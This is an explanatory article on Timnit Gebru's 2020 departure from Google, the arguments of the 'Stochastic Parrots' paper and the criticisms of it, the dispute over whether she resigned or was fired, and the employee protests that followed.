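# Timnit Gebru's departure from Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper (2020–2021)

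## The Ethical AI team and what the paper argued

In November 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names. Her employment ended on 2 December. Google says she resigned, and Gebru says Google fired her. People still disagree about whether the company was objecting to a weak paper or suppressing criticism of a technology it profited from.

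### The people and the team

Gebru studied electrical engineering at Stanford, worked on audio circuitry at Apple and then returned to Stanford for a doctorate in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In 2018, while at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini, an MIT student, published Gender Shades, which showed that commercial software identified gender almost perfectly from white men's faces but did badly on Black women's. She joined Google that September. These details come from *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), a Wired article that seems to rest mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side of the story, as Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* pointed out the same month.

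Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images in words, had moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and started a small group for ethical AI research in late 2017. She offered to lead it jointly with Gebru. Both women reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran of Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI lab. Bengio reported to Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Google Brain and ran Google's research division. Megan Kacholia, a vice president, gave the order to withdraw the paper. Emily Bender, who shared first authorship with Gebru, was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington.

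The Ethical AI team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists. It mainly did research, but members also pressed product groups for changes. When they noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" for engineers, one of them spoke privately with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually removed gendered pronouns from the feature. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short descriptions of the conditions under which an algorithm works well or badly, and Google's cloud division adopted them. Google had other groups working on what it called responsible AI, with closer ties to its business priorities.

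### Large language models and Google's interest in them

A language model is a system trained to predict text. It estimates how likely each candidate is to fill a gap, given the words before the gap or on both sides of it. A large language model has hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from enormous collections of text. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, explained that the industry was excited because models that learned to fill gaps could also answer questions about a passage or summarise it, tasks that had each needed specially trained software.

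Google researchers invented the design behind these models, the Transformer, in 2017. In October 2019 Dean and two search executives told journalists that a language model called BERT was now helping Google Search interpret long queries. One journalist asked whether BERT might learn sexist patterns. Dean replied that Google looked for this in its launches and research and, according to Simonite, cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. Another asked whether the advertising team used BERT, and an executive said it surely did. Kahn saw a clear incentive for Google to encourage the use of BERT, because it ran best on Google's own processors, which other companies could only rent through Google's cloud business. In June 2020 OpenAI, a rival backed by Microsoft, drew wide press coverage with GPT-3, a much larger model that wrote fluent prose on request.

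### How the paper began, and its seven authors

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited theirs. The same month Gebru wrote to ask Bender whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of her team.

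"Stochastic Parrots" reviewed other researchers' findings and made recommendations based on them. It included no new experiments, and Mitchell expected people to find it boring. An academic who saw the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road", and Language Log later called the published text "bland and uncontroversial".

The paper had seven authors, though early press reports counted six. Kahn counted Gebru, four other Google scientists and one University of Washington researcher, while MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reported that four of the six were from Google. The published paper's acknowledgements say that it was the work of seven authors, some of whom had to remove their names because their employer required it. Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), list all her co-authors as Gebru,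 McMillan-Major, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

Four names appear on the published version: Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell, with the affiliation "The Aether". Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson appear only in the list of people thanked for comments, which also includes Bengio.

### The argument

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published the paper in March 2021. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, begin with how fast the models had grown. A selection from their figures:

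| Model | Year | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2019 | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| MegatronLM | 2019 | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| T-NLG | 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | 2021 | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C, the number of parameters grew about 4,600-fold and the amount of training text about 47-fold. Google researchers released Switch-C in January 2021, after Gebru's exit, so it must have been added to the paper after Google objected to the draft. "Stochastic Parrots" predicted that models would keep growing as long as larger ones scored better, and asked what risks this growth carried.

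"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the energy and money needed to train large language models. It draws on a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one translation model with neural architecture search, an automated trial of thousands of designs, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Training the language model BERT once took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. Strubell's group also estimated that a gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, cost about $150,000 in computing.

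Bender and colleagues also argue that the people climate change hits first seldom benefit from the models. They ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

The second concern is the training text itself. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that a large sample of the web does not necessarily represent everyone, because each step of collection narrows the range of voices. Developers gathered GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors put the share of women and girls at between 8.8% and 15%. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a large crawl of the web by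 keeping pages that resembled those linked from Reddit. Google trained Switch-C on a collection that excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words concern sex, so the filter also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another.

The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than the Wikipedia ones because they cover only the people who picked the links, and only in one country. The people who wrote the linked pages may have been a different group. The figures do show that a narrow set of people had a large influence on what counted as good text.

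"Stochastic Parrots" also describes documentation debt, in which a dataset can become both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Nobody can then work out what a model learned from or trace a harm to its source. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers. Gebru had argued for something similar at Microsoft in Datasheets for Datasets, a proposal modelled on the specification sheets for electronic components.

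The phrase in the title comes from the third strand of the argument, which is Bender's field. Linguists treat language as pairs of form and meaning. Language models train on form only, the authors say, so high scores on tests of understanding must come from somewhere else, and they point to studies in which scores fell once researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. Hence the definition. A language model is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities about how they combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means governed by chance.)

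"Stochastic Parrots" argues that when people read, they form a picture of who is speaking and what that person believes and intends, even when the writer is a stranger or dead. They do the same with a model's output, though nobody behind it meant anything or answers for its truth. Readers may therefore trust fluent text that is false, or absorb prejudices that the model has picked up and repeated. The paper describes the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook greeting, "good morning", as "attack them". It also cites a study in which GPT-3 wrote convincingly as a conspiracy theorist, an ability that could let extremists fill a recruiting forum with invented supporters.

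Most of the recommendations concern planning. Bender and colleagues advise researchers to weigh environmental impact and financial cost before they build, report energy use, curate data for the task at hand and identify the people a system might hurt. They also recommend "pre-mortems", exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. They do not call for a ban, and they discuss a benefit they would not want to lose, better automatic captions for deaf people. They ask whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others can detect it. They use their strongest language about software that imitates people, which they call "a bright line in ethical AI development".

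### Dean's objections

After Gebru's exit, Dean told Google's researchers by email that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He meant recent work on making language models more energy-efficient and on reducing their bias. He brought up the energy research so often that, according to Simonite, some colleagues joked that his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three".

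Four months later he and his co-authors quantified this. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) re-examined the architecture search behind the 284-tonne figure, which Google's own researchers had run. Strubell's group had multiplied the number of chips, the number of training steps, the hours per step and the emissions per chip-hour. With 8 chips, 979 million steps and 0.00028 hours per step, that gave 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. But Google had used a small stand-in for its search, not full-size models. Each step needed 2.3 times less computation because the model was simpler, and another 8 times less because the step processed an eighth as much text. The corrected inputs give 15.2 tonnes, so this misreading alone inflated the estimate 18.7 times. Google's specialised processors and efficient data centre reduce the figure further to 3.2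 tonnes, 88 times below the original.

This is a serious correction, and the paper's wording is also misleading. Bender and colleagues present the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a model, but the figure is for an architecture search, which is done once and produces a design that others can reuse many times. By using the design from this search, a later Google chatbot, Meena, saved about 15 times the energy the search had used.

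However, the correction does not show carelessness in "Stochastic Parrots". The paper quoted a published estimate and came out a month before the correction, which appeared in April 2021. Patterson and colleagues concede that Google's paper had scattered the necessary details over several subsections, and they thank Strubell for suggestions.

It does not remove the general concern either. The same study estimates that training GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the disputed figure. By contrast, Google's four large models together used less than 0.005% of the energy the company consumed in 2019. The first comparison seems more relevant to the footprint of a single model, and the second to a company's total. Neither includes the energy that models use once they are in service, which both groups of researchers thought could be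 larger.

On efficiency, the published version of "Stochastic Parrots" covers several methods of shrinking models, the "Green AI" proposal to judge research by its efficiency, a workshop on the subject, online tools for measuring energy use, and the advice to train where electricity is cleaner. It uses GShard and Switch-C as examples of enormous models but doesn't mention that they activate only a small fraction of their parameters for each word. GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it took 24 megawatt-hours, about a fiftieth of the energy used to train GPT-3. Google had described GShard in 2020, so Dean had a fair point here, though one more paragraph could have addressed it.

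"Stochastic Parrots" cites a great deal of work on measuring bias and on documenting data and models. It says much less about techniques for removing bias from a trained model, and it expresses doubt that any audit could find all of it, since auditors must know in advance which groups to check. Someone who works on debiasing techniques might well have found this unsatisfying.

The published version came out after Dean's email and has 158 references where the draft had 128, so it cannot by itself show whether he described the draft fairly. But MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found that it already mentioned research on cutting computing costs and measuring bias, and argued that these efforts were not enough. Bender told the magazine she was "very open" to adding references. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. In April 2021 Dean co-authored a study saying that Bender,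 Gebru and their co-authors "raise several legitimate issues". His objections were partly right, and were the kind of referee's comments that normally lead to a revision.

### Goldberg's criticism

The most substantial outside criticism in the weeks around publication concerned the paper's framing. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher, endorsed most of the paper's content and urged people to read it, but thought the question in its subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", was the wrong one. He argued that small models can also waste energy, learn from bad data and repeat slurs, and that developers might treat them as safe if the public came to equate danger with size. He gave the Switch Transformer as an example of a model that was both huge and efficient. Energy figures that Patterson and colleagues published three months later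 support his example, showing that the model had almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about a seventh of the energy.

Gebru answered on social media that "model size" in the paper also meant the size of the training data. Goldberg was unpersuaded. He wrote that the paper showed that more data does not guarantee diversity, but not that more data does harm.

Goldberg is right about energy, but he goes too far in saying that none of the paper's concerns is about size. Documentation debt grows with the dataset, since people can read and describe 16 gigabytes of text far more easily than 745. "Stochastic Parrots" also cites an experiment in which larger models revealed personal information from their training data more readily than smaller ones. A reader replying to Goldberg's piece added that larger models are harder to interpret, and that few researchers have the hardware to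 examine the largest ones.

His second complaint was political. He read the section on harms as a demand that models use language the way the authors think people should, when a language model might reasonably reflect how people actually use it, slurs included. A filter must also be trained on slurs to catch them. After exchanges with Gebru and others, he added that the section could also be read as a list of hazards for developers to keep in mind, which would resolve most of the disagreement. The text supports this milder reading, because the harms it lists occur only if someone puts the output in front of people. Bender replied on Twitter that text from the web is not a natural sample of how people use language.

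### The claims in late 2026

AI's total energy use is now much larger than that of the training runs the two sides argued over. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, predicted that emissions from training would fall over the decade if the field adopted efficient models, chips and data centres. They were reassured that the world's data centres had used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, but data centres' electricity use has since grown much faster. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency projected that this use would more than double from its 2024 level to about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, with servers built for AI accounting for roughly half of the increase. These totals include running the models as well as training them, so they are not a strict test of the 2022 forecast.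 They do suggest that the advice in "Stochastic Parrots" to consider environmental impact first has held up better than the 284-tonne figure used to support it.

The parrot description has held up less well, at least as an account of what AI can do. "Haphazardly stitching" poorly describes a system that can complete a long argument without a mistake. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

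Such proofs do not refute the other parts of the idea, because "stochastic parrot" was never a single claim, as a later essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, points out. A proof checker establishes that each step follows from the rules, but not whether the system that wrote the steps means anything by them. According to a comment on that essay, Mitchell has since distinguished language models from the "AI systems" built around them, which she does not regard as parrots. There is also still no proof checker to catch false medical advice that a chatbot gives in confident prose, and the reader is still inclined to believe that somebody meant it.

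## From approval to exit, October to December 2020

In early October 2020, the paper passed Google's publication review, the internal approval that researchers need before submitting work outside the company. Eight weeks later, Gebru no longer worked at Google. Her last days there are fairly well documented because her email to a mailing list and Kacholia's final answer are public in full. The email setting out Gebru's conditions, which Google treated as a resignation, does not seem to be public. Most of what is known about November comes from Gebru's account.

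| Date (2020) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 October | Gebru submits the paper for publication review and gets approval | Press reports; Dean confirms the short notice |
| October | Dean tells Gebru he would learn from reading the draft | A press report that quotes the exchange |
| 19 November | Kacholia orders the paper's withdrawal or the removal of the Google names | Gebru's account; Dean confirms the decision against the paper |
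| 26 November | Bengio reads the confidential feedback aloud | Gebru's memory and notes she made at the time |
| 27 November | Gebru sends a six-page reply | Gebru's account |
| 30 November | Kacholia asks for confirmation | Gebru's account |
| 1 December | Gebru sends the conditions email | Descriptions from both sides |
| 1 December | Gebru sends the list email | Full text |
| 2 December | Kacholia ends Gebru's employment | Full text, as Gebru posted it |
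| 3 December | Dean writes to staff | Full text |

### The approval and the order to withdraw

Gebru submitted the paper for review on 7 October and had approval the next day, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) dates the approval to September and attributes it to a subject-matter expert and Bengio, Gebru's manager. October seems more likely, because Gebru and Bender only began the paper in September and Dean later complained that reviewers had received it a day before the conference deadline.

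Several senior people at Google had heard about the paper by then or soon afterwards. Gebru told the company's public relations and policy staff about it in September, The Verge Today (2020) reported, citing the Washington Post. In October Dean gave her a glowing annual review and suggested that she work with other teams on keeping language software consistent with Google's AI principles. She told him about the draft, and he replied, "Definitely not my area of expertise, but would definitely learn from reading it." She also mentioned it to Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal panel that reviewed new technology. Croak thought it sounded interesting and asked for a copy, but the dispute broke out before Gebru could send one. Simonite reported both exchanges.

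At about 2 p.m. on Thursday 19 November, a meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar for 4:30 that afternoon. There, Kacholia told her "it has been decided" that she must withdraw the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, and that Gebru could instead remove her own name and those of her team members. The conference allowed changes until the end of January, so the November date had nothing to do with its schedule.

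Two weeks after her exit, Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had started crying when she heard the order. She had grown tired of arguing about diversity and had hoped she could at least get her research done.

Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the document proposed no specific edits. It criticized the paper for treating its topics "casually" and being too bleak, and claimed that Google had "engineered" all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Dean did not mention this last objection, the one most directly about Google's products, when he told staff the reasons for the decision. Google later told Simonite that managers had not been more open with their feedback because they feared Gebru would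 spread it around the company.

She spent the rest of the holiday writing a six-page reply, "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", which asked how she might revise the paper and whether Google wanted her to add a section or remove one. She had already sent the draft to people who built large language models, studied their biases or used them, and to people likely to disagree with her, and she had a document of their comments to work through. She sent Kacholia the reply on 27 November and wrote that she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders".

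On Monday 30 November, by Gebru's account, Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names from it. That day Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on legal protection for ethical AI researchers, like that for whistleblowers.

### The two emails of 1 December

Gebru emailed her conditions to Kacholia. According to Simonite, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for future research. He writes that if Google refused, she would leave once she had had time to make sure her team would not be too destabilised. Dean told staff that she had demanded the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and their exact feedback, and that she would otherwise "work on an end date". Kacholia's reply refers to conditions "#1 and #2", so the email evidently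 numbered them and may have listed others.

Gebru's summary is close to Dean's. She tweeted that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her vacation, MIT Technology Review reported at the time. In an interview carried by Alabama Public Radio, she said she would have talked to her manager about it. Dean presented her conditions as terms for staying at Google, while Simonite presents them as terms for removing her name from the paper. They were probably both, since a refusal would have led to her leaving. According to all the accounts, she named no date.

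The list email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain and their supporters. The email, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, does not mention resigning. Gebru wrote that only about 14% of the organisation's hires that year were women, and that Bengio had hired 39% but received no reward for it. She advised readers to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". Without naming Kacholia or the paper, she described the sudden meeting and the order to withdraw, and asked whether anyone else had ever received feedback through a confidential document sent to human resources. She recommended working to hold leaders accountable and to bring pressure from outside, as she believed the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress, had done when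 it first made technology companies report their diversity figures.

Dean paraphrased Gebru loosely when he told staff that she had urged hundreds of colleagues to stop work on "critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). She dismissed Google's diversity targets and its talk of mentoring as pointless, but she wanted her colleagues to change tactics, not to give up. Many companies would still object to a manager advising employees, as she did, to seek outside pressure on their employer.

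### Kacholia's answer and Dean's email

On the evening of 2 December, Gebru was on a road trip in Austin, Texas, when a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduces the email's text as Gebru tweeted it.

Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to conditions 1 and 2, respected Gebru's decision to leave as a result, and accepted her resignation. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, because parts of the list email, sent to non-managers, were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The resignation would take effect that day. Google would mail her final paycheck, and someone would contact her after her vacation about returning her equipment.

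Google also cut off her work account. Gebru tweeted that Dean had fired her for the list email, then explained that nobody had used the word "fired" and that she assumed Kacholia had cleared the message with him. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote, but Kacholia had told Gebru's team that she had. According to Vice, Bengio, the manager with whom Gebru had expected to discuss a departure date, did not know of any resignation.

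The next morning, Dean wrote to Google's researchers that the paper had come too late for a proper review and had ignored relevant research, and that Gebru had set conditions for staying. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he added. He complained about the list email in a separate paragraph but did not mention that Google had used it as a reason to bring forward her last day, so anyone who read only his message would have thought she had simply quit.

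### Resigned or fired

Google argues that Gebru set conditions in an email, said she would leave if the company refused them, and that the company refused. An employer has no duty to accept a list of demands, and can reasonably expect someone who writes such an email to leave. VentureBeat reported that both Gebru and Mitchell denied that Gebru had ever offered to resign. That denial is hard to reconcile with the email, even as Gebru herself summarized it.

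Gebru's better argument is that she had not given notice. She had said she would leave under certain circumstances and expected to discuss when. Google set the date itself, and she lost the chance to reconsider or prepare her team.

Vice reported that California law supported Gebru, because a worker who offers a leaving date and loses the job immediately counts as fired. The official guidance is narrower. *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, which California's Employment Development Department uses to decide unemployment claims, treats such a case as a discharge only if the employee loses wages. The rule comes from a California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board decision about a woman who gave notice in October 1968 that she would leave on 15 November. Her employer let her work only until 31 October and did not pay her for the remaining two weeks, so the board decided that the employer had discharged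 her. In another case, an employer sent a woman home on 26 December but paid her until the end of the month, the date she had chosen, and the board decided that she had quit.

CalChamber Alert's *Issues to Consider If You Cut Short a Quitting Employee’s Time* (2018) similarly warns employers that cutting short a notice period counts as an involuntary separation for final pay and unemployment insurance.

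This fits Gebru's case only roughly, because she had given no date from which to count lost wages. Kacholia's mention of a final paycheck suggests that Gebru's pay stopped on 2 December, but it does not seem to be public whether Google paid her anything more.

The state's guidance also contains a precedent that helps Google. An employee resigned, effective when her employer found a replacement. A few days before the replacement started, the employer told her not to come back, but the board still treated her as having quit. So a resignation can be valid even if its timing depends on the employer. But that employee had already decided to leave, whereas Gebru had asked for changes that might have kept her. Under another precedent, which favours Gebru, the test is whether the employee could have continued working on the day the job ended, and Gebru could not.

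The guidance has a separate category, neither a quit nor a discharge, for cases in which each side reasonably believes that the other ended the job. There was no such misunderstanding about timing here, since Kacholia acknowledged that Gebru's email implied a later departure but chose an earlier date.

The documents therefore support "fired" better than "resigned" for what happened on 2 December. Gebru had offered to leave later if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them and ended her employment at once, citing her criticism of the company as the reason for not waiting. Google can fairly say that she would probably have left soon anyway. The unemployment rules do not settle whether the dismissal was lawful or whether it was retaliation.

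### The two-week rule

Dean also accused the authors, in writing, of breaking procedure. He said that Google required two weeks for review, but that they had shared the paper with a day's notice and someone had then approved and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. He added that a "cross functional team" had later examined the paper and found it inadequate. Google had introduced a separate sensitive-topics review that year, but Dean described this examination as part of the regular process.

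Gebru's team replied on 7 December in a public letter published by the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change. The team had collected data on internal approvals. Vice reported that most came right before the deadline and 41% came after it.

These figures make it very hard to believe that Google normally insisted on a finished review before submission. They do not fully rebut Dean's argument, because a paper can enter review three weeks before a deadline and still receive approval late, so the timing of approvals does not show how much notice the authors gave. It also does not show how often Google ordered researchers to withdraw papers that it had already approved. The team also complained that Google applied the policy "unevenly and discriminatorily", but testing that claim would require a comparison between groups of authors, which the 41% figure alone does not provide.

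Other evidence suggests that the review was unusual. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Other Google researchers told Simonite that papers on AI often made people at the company nervous, but that authors could usually work through managers' objections. Gebru's team wrote in its letter that the authors had received no written feedback and no opportunity to revise, although the final version was not due for more than a month. The team added that nearly 30 colleagues had looked at the draft before it entered the review system.

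Dean was probably right that the formal notice was short. Gebru had informally told him, Croak and the policy staff about the paper, but that did not give them a text to review. The short notice does not explain why Google would not let the authors correct the paper while the conference still allowed it. The breach of procedure could have justified a late review and a demand for changes, but it does little to justify an order to withdraw.

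### Why Google acted

Both Gebru and Google trace her exit to the request to withdraw the paper, as Fortune (2020) reported. But Google made two decisions, to block the paper and to end her employment, and its reasons for each may have differed.

Commercial interest is the most plausible explanation for blocking the paper. Google Search already used BERT and, according to Vice, had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter. Gebru remembered Kacholia saying that product leaders were among the objectors, and the feedback that Bengio read out defended Google's own uses of the technology. A Google employee with experience of publication review told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Vice that there was "no question" that Google had used censorship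 to retaliate against Gebru. This was an informed outsider's inference, as Whittaker had left Google in 2019 after clashing with its management. The commercial explanation is open to doubt because the paper was mild and discussed OpenAI's GPT-3 as well as BERT, Dean himself had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's drawbacks, and no published document shows an executive worrying about revenue.

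The order to withdraw the paper came twelve days before the list email, so the email cannot explain it. Kacholia did cite the email as the reason for the speed of Gebru's exit, and Google gave Gebru no other reason for it in writing. Gebru's supporters called it a pretext, but before the email Kacholia had asked only for the paper to be withdrawn or the names removed, and had not suggested that Gebru should leave.

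Relations between Gebru and Google had been bad for some time. After the 2018 walkout over Google's treatment of women, Gebru wrote to the same mailing list about "toxic men" and the shortage of women in senior jobs, and had to meet Dean and a human resources representative. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document alleging that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags". She and a colleague also warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After he left Google, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own. They did, and their lawyers warned Google that it had a duty to represent its employees. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that when she wanted to become a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of others, whether she knew she could be fired. She later tweeted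 that human resources leaders "have had it in for me since day 1", The Hill reported.

Some colleagues found Gebru difficult. One Google researcher, speaking anonymously, described her behaviour as "very far outside the norm" and recalled a heated argument on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. The argument began when Gebru replied to an enthusiastic post about a new text generator by warning about racist and sexist output, then criticised people for ignoring her. She agreed that it became heated but thought it had been productive.

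Earlier conflicts seem to have affected how managers handled the paper, though none of this proves that those conflicts led Google to block it. Google said it withheld the feedback because it did not trust what Gebru would do with it. Managers might have emailed the document to an author they trusted, who might then have revised the paper.

The evidence for rivalry between teams is weaker. Some people speculated to Simonite that Google's other responsible-AI groups felt Gebru and her co-authors were intruding on their territory. Two of those groups had attended the September meeting on language models without her team. This is consistent with rivalry, but nobody has shown that either group asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

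Dean accepted responsibility for the outcome, which he called a decision "that Megan and I ultimately made". It is less clear who persuaded them. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she could not imagine Dean starting the process and suspected certain vice presidents, whom she did not name. In June 2021, Simonite still could not establish who had wanted the paper blocked or why. Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, which Simon & Schuster plans to publish on 16 February 2027, may provide more information. On her Mastodon profile, Gebru says she was fired for writing about the dangers of large language models and drawing attention to discrimination at work.

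## Protest, Google's response and the firing of Margaret Mitchell

### The petition

By the morning of 4 December, two days after Gebru's exit, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed a petition supporting her, Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*.

The petition came from Google Walkout for Real Change. The group's name refers to a 2018 walkout in which about 20,000 employees protested Google's handling of sexual harassment claims. Some of them sent the company a list of demands for reform. Google stopped forcing employees to take workplace claims to private arbitration but had not met most of the other demands two years later, according to Eidelson and Bergen (2020) in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*.

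The petition made three demands, which the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants later quoted in a pledge for students, *Stop the Tech-Talent Pipeline! #RecruitMeNot until Google meets accountability demands*. The first was that Dean, Kacholia and the others involved meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they came to reject the paper. The second was that Google publicly explain the order to withdraw it. The third was that Google's research division make an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", with clear guidelines on how it would review papers. None of these demands was for Gebru's reinstatement, although CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) reported that the petition called for it.

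By the time of the student pledge, 2,695 Google employees and 4,302 outside supporters had signed. Employees signed on an internal page, while outsiders sent an email, preferably from an institutional address, so the employee count is probably more reliable. Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee who supported Gebru, gives these details in his alphabetworkers newsletter, *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*. He believed the people running the Walkout group's account had also left the company.

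Some AI researchers went further and refused to review Google's papers. One announced that he was listing google.com as a conflict of interest, according to Computing's *Google employees express anger over 'sacking' of Timnit Gebru*. Reviewers normally declare a conflict of interest to avoid judging the work of people close to them.

### Pichai's memo of 9 December

A week after Gebru's exit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told all employees in a memo that her departure had "seeded doubts" and led some of them to question their place at Google. He apologised for that and promised to restore their trust. NPR's *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* (2020) quotes much of the memo. Pichai also announced a review of the circumstances of her exit, to find out where Google could have "led a more respectful process".

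CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* (2020) pointed out that the memo called the exit neither a firing nor a resignation. Pichai wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman had left "unhappily". He did not apologise to her or say that the company had been wrong to end her employment.

On Twitter, Gebru paraphrased Pichai's memo as being sorry for how things had played out but "not sorry for what we did to her yet". She also objected to its description of a review that would consider "everything from de-escalation strategies to new processes", and told Google not to paint her as an "angry Black woman" who needed de-escalating. Pichai had not said whose behaviour needed de-escalation, and he may have meant the managers'. But her reading was natural, because nobody at Google had described the managers as out of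 control.

Ifeoma Ozoma, who had left Pinterest after raising complaints of her own, told Axios that Pinterest had issued almost the same memo about her (*Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire*, 2020). She criticised journalists, including those at Axios, for presenting Pichai's memo as an olive branch. A Google employee who spoke to NPR anonymously called the memo "meaningless PR".

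### The two letters of 16 December

The Ethical AI team answered with a letter of its own, "The future of Ethical AI at Google". Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist, sent it to Pichai on the team's behalf. It asked for much more than the petition had:

- Google should offer Gebru a job at a higher level than her old one.
- Kacholia should no longer be in the team's reporting line.
- Dean and Kacholia should apologise to Gebru, and managers should stop calling her exit a resignation.
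- Google should explain the dismissal, make its reviews of papers transparent and investigate how it handles complaints about working conditions.
- It should commit publicly to research integrity and give its leaders training in racial literacy.
- It should not punish anyone who had spoken up for Gebru.

The team accused Kacholia of bypassing Bengio to dismiss Gebru. Bengio's public statement supports this. He wrote that he, like the rest of his team, "was stunned and is trying to make sense of all this".

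In the letter, the team also wrote that its research had to be able to "contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas", as Eidelson and Bergen quoted it, and to examine competitors' AI just as critically. Google could have met most of the other demands with an apology, a reorganisation or a new policy, but this one would have required it to keep paying for work that might cost it money. Team members were also worried about their own treatment and, according to NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020), wrote that Google often sidelined employees who stood up for colleagues rather than firing them outright.

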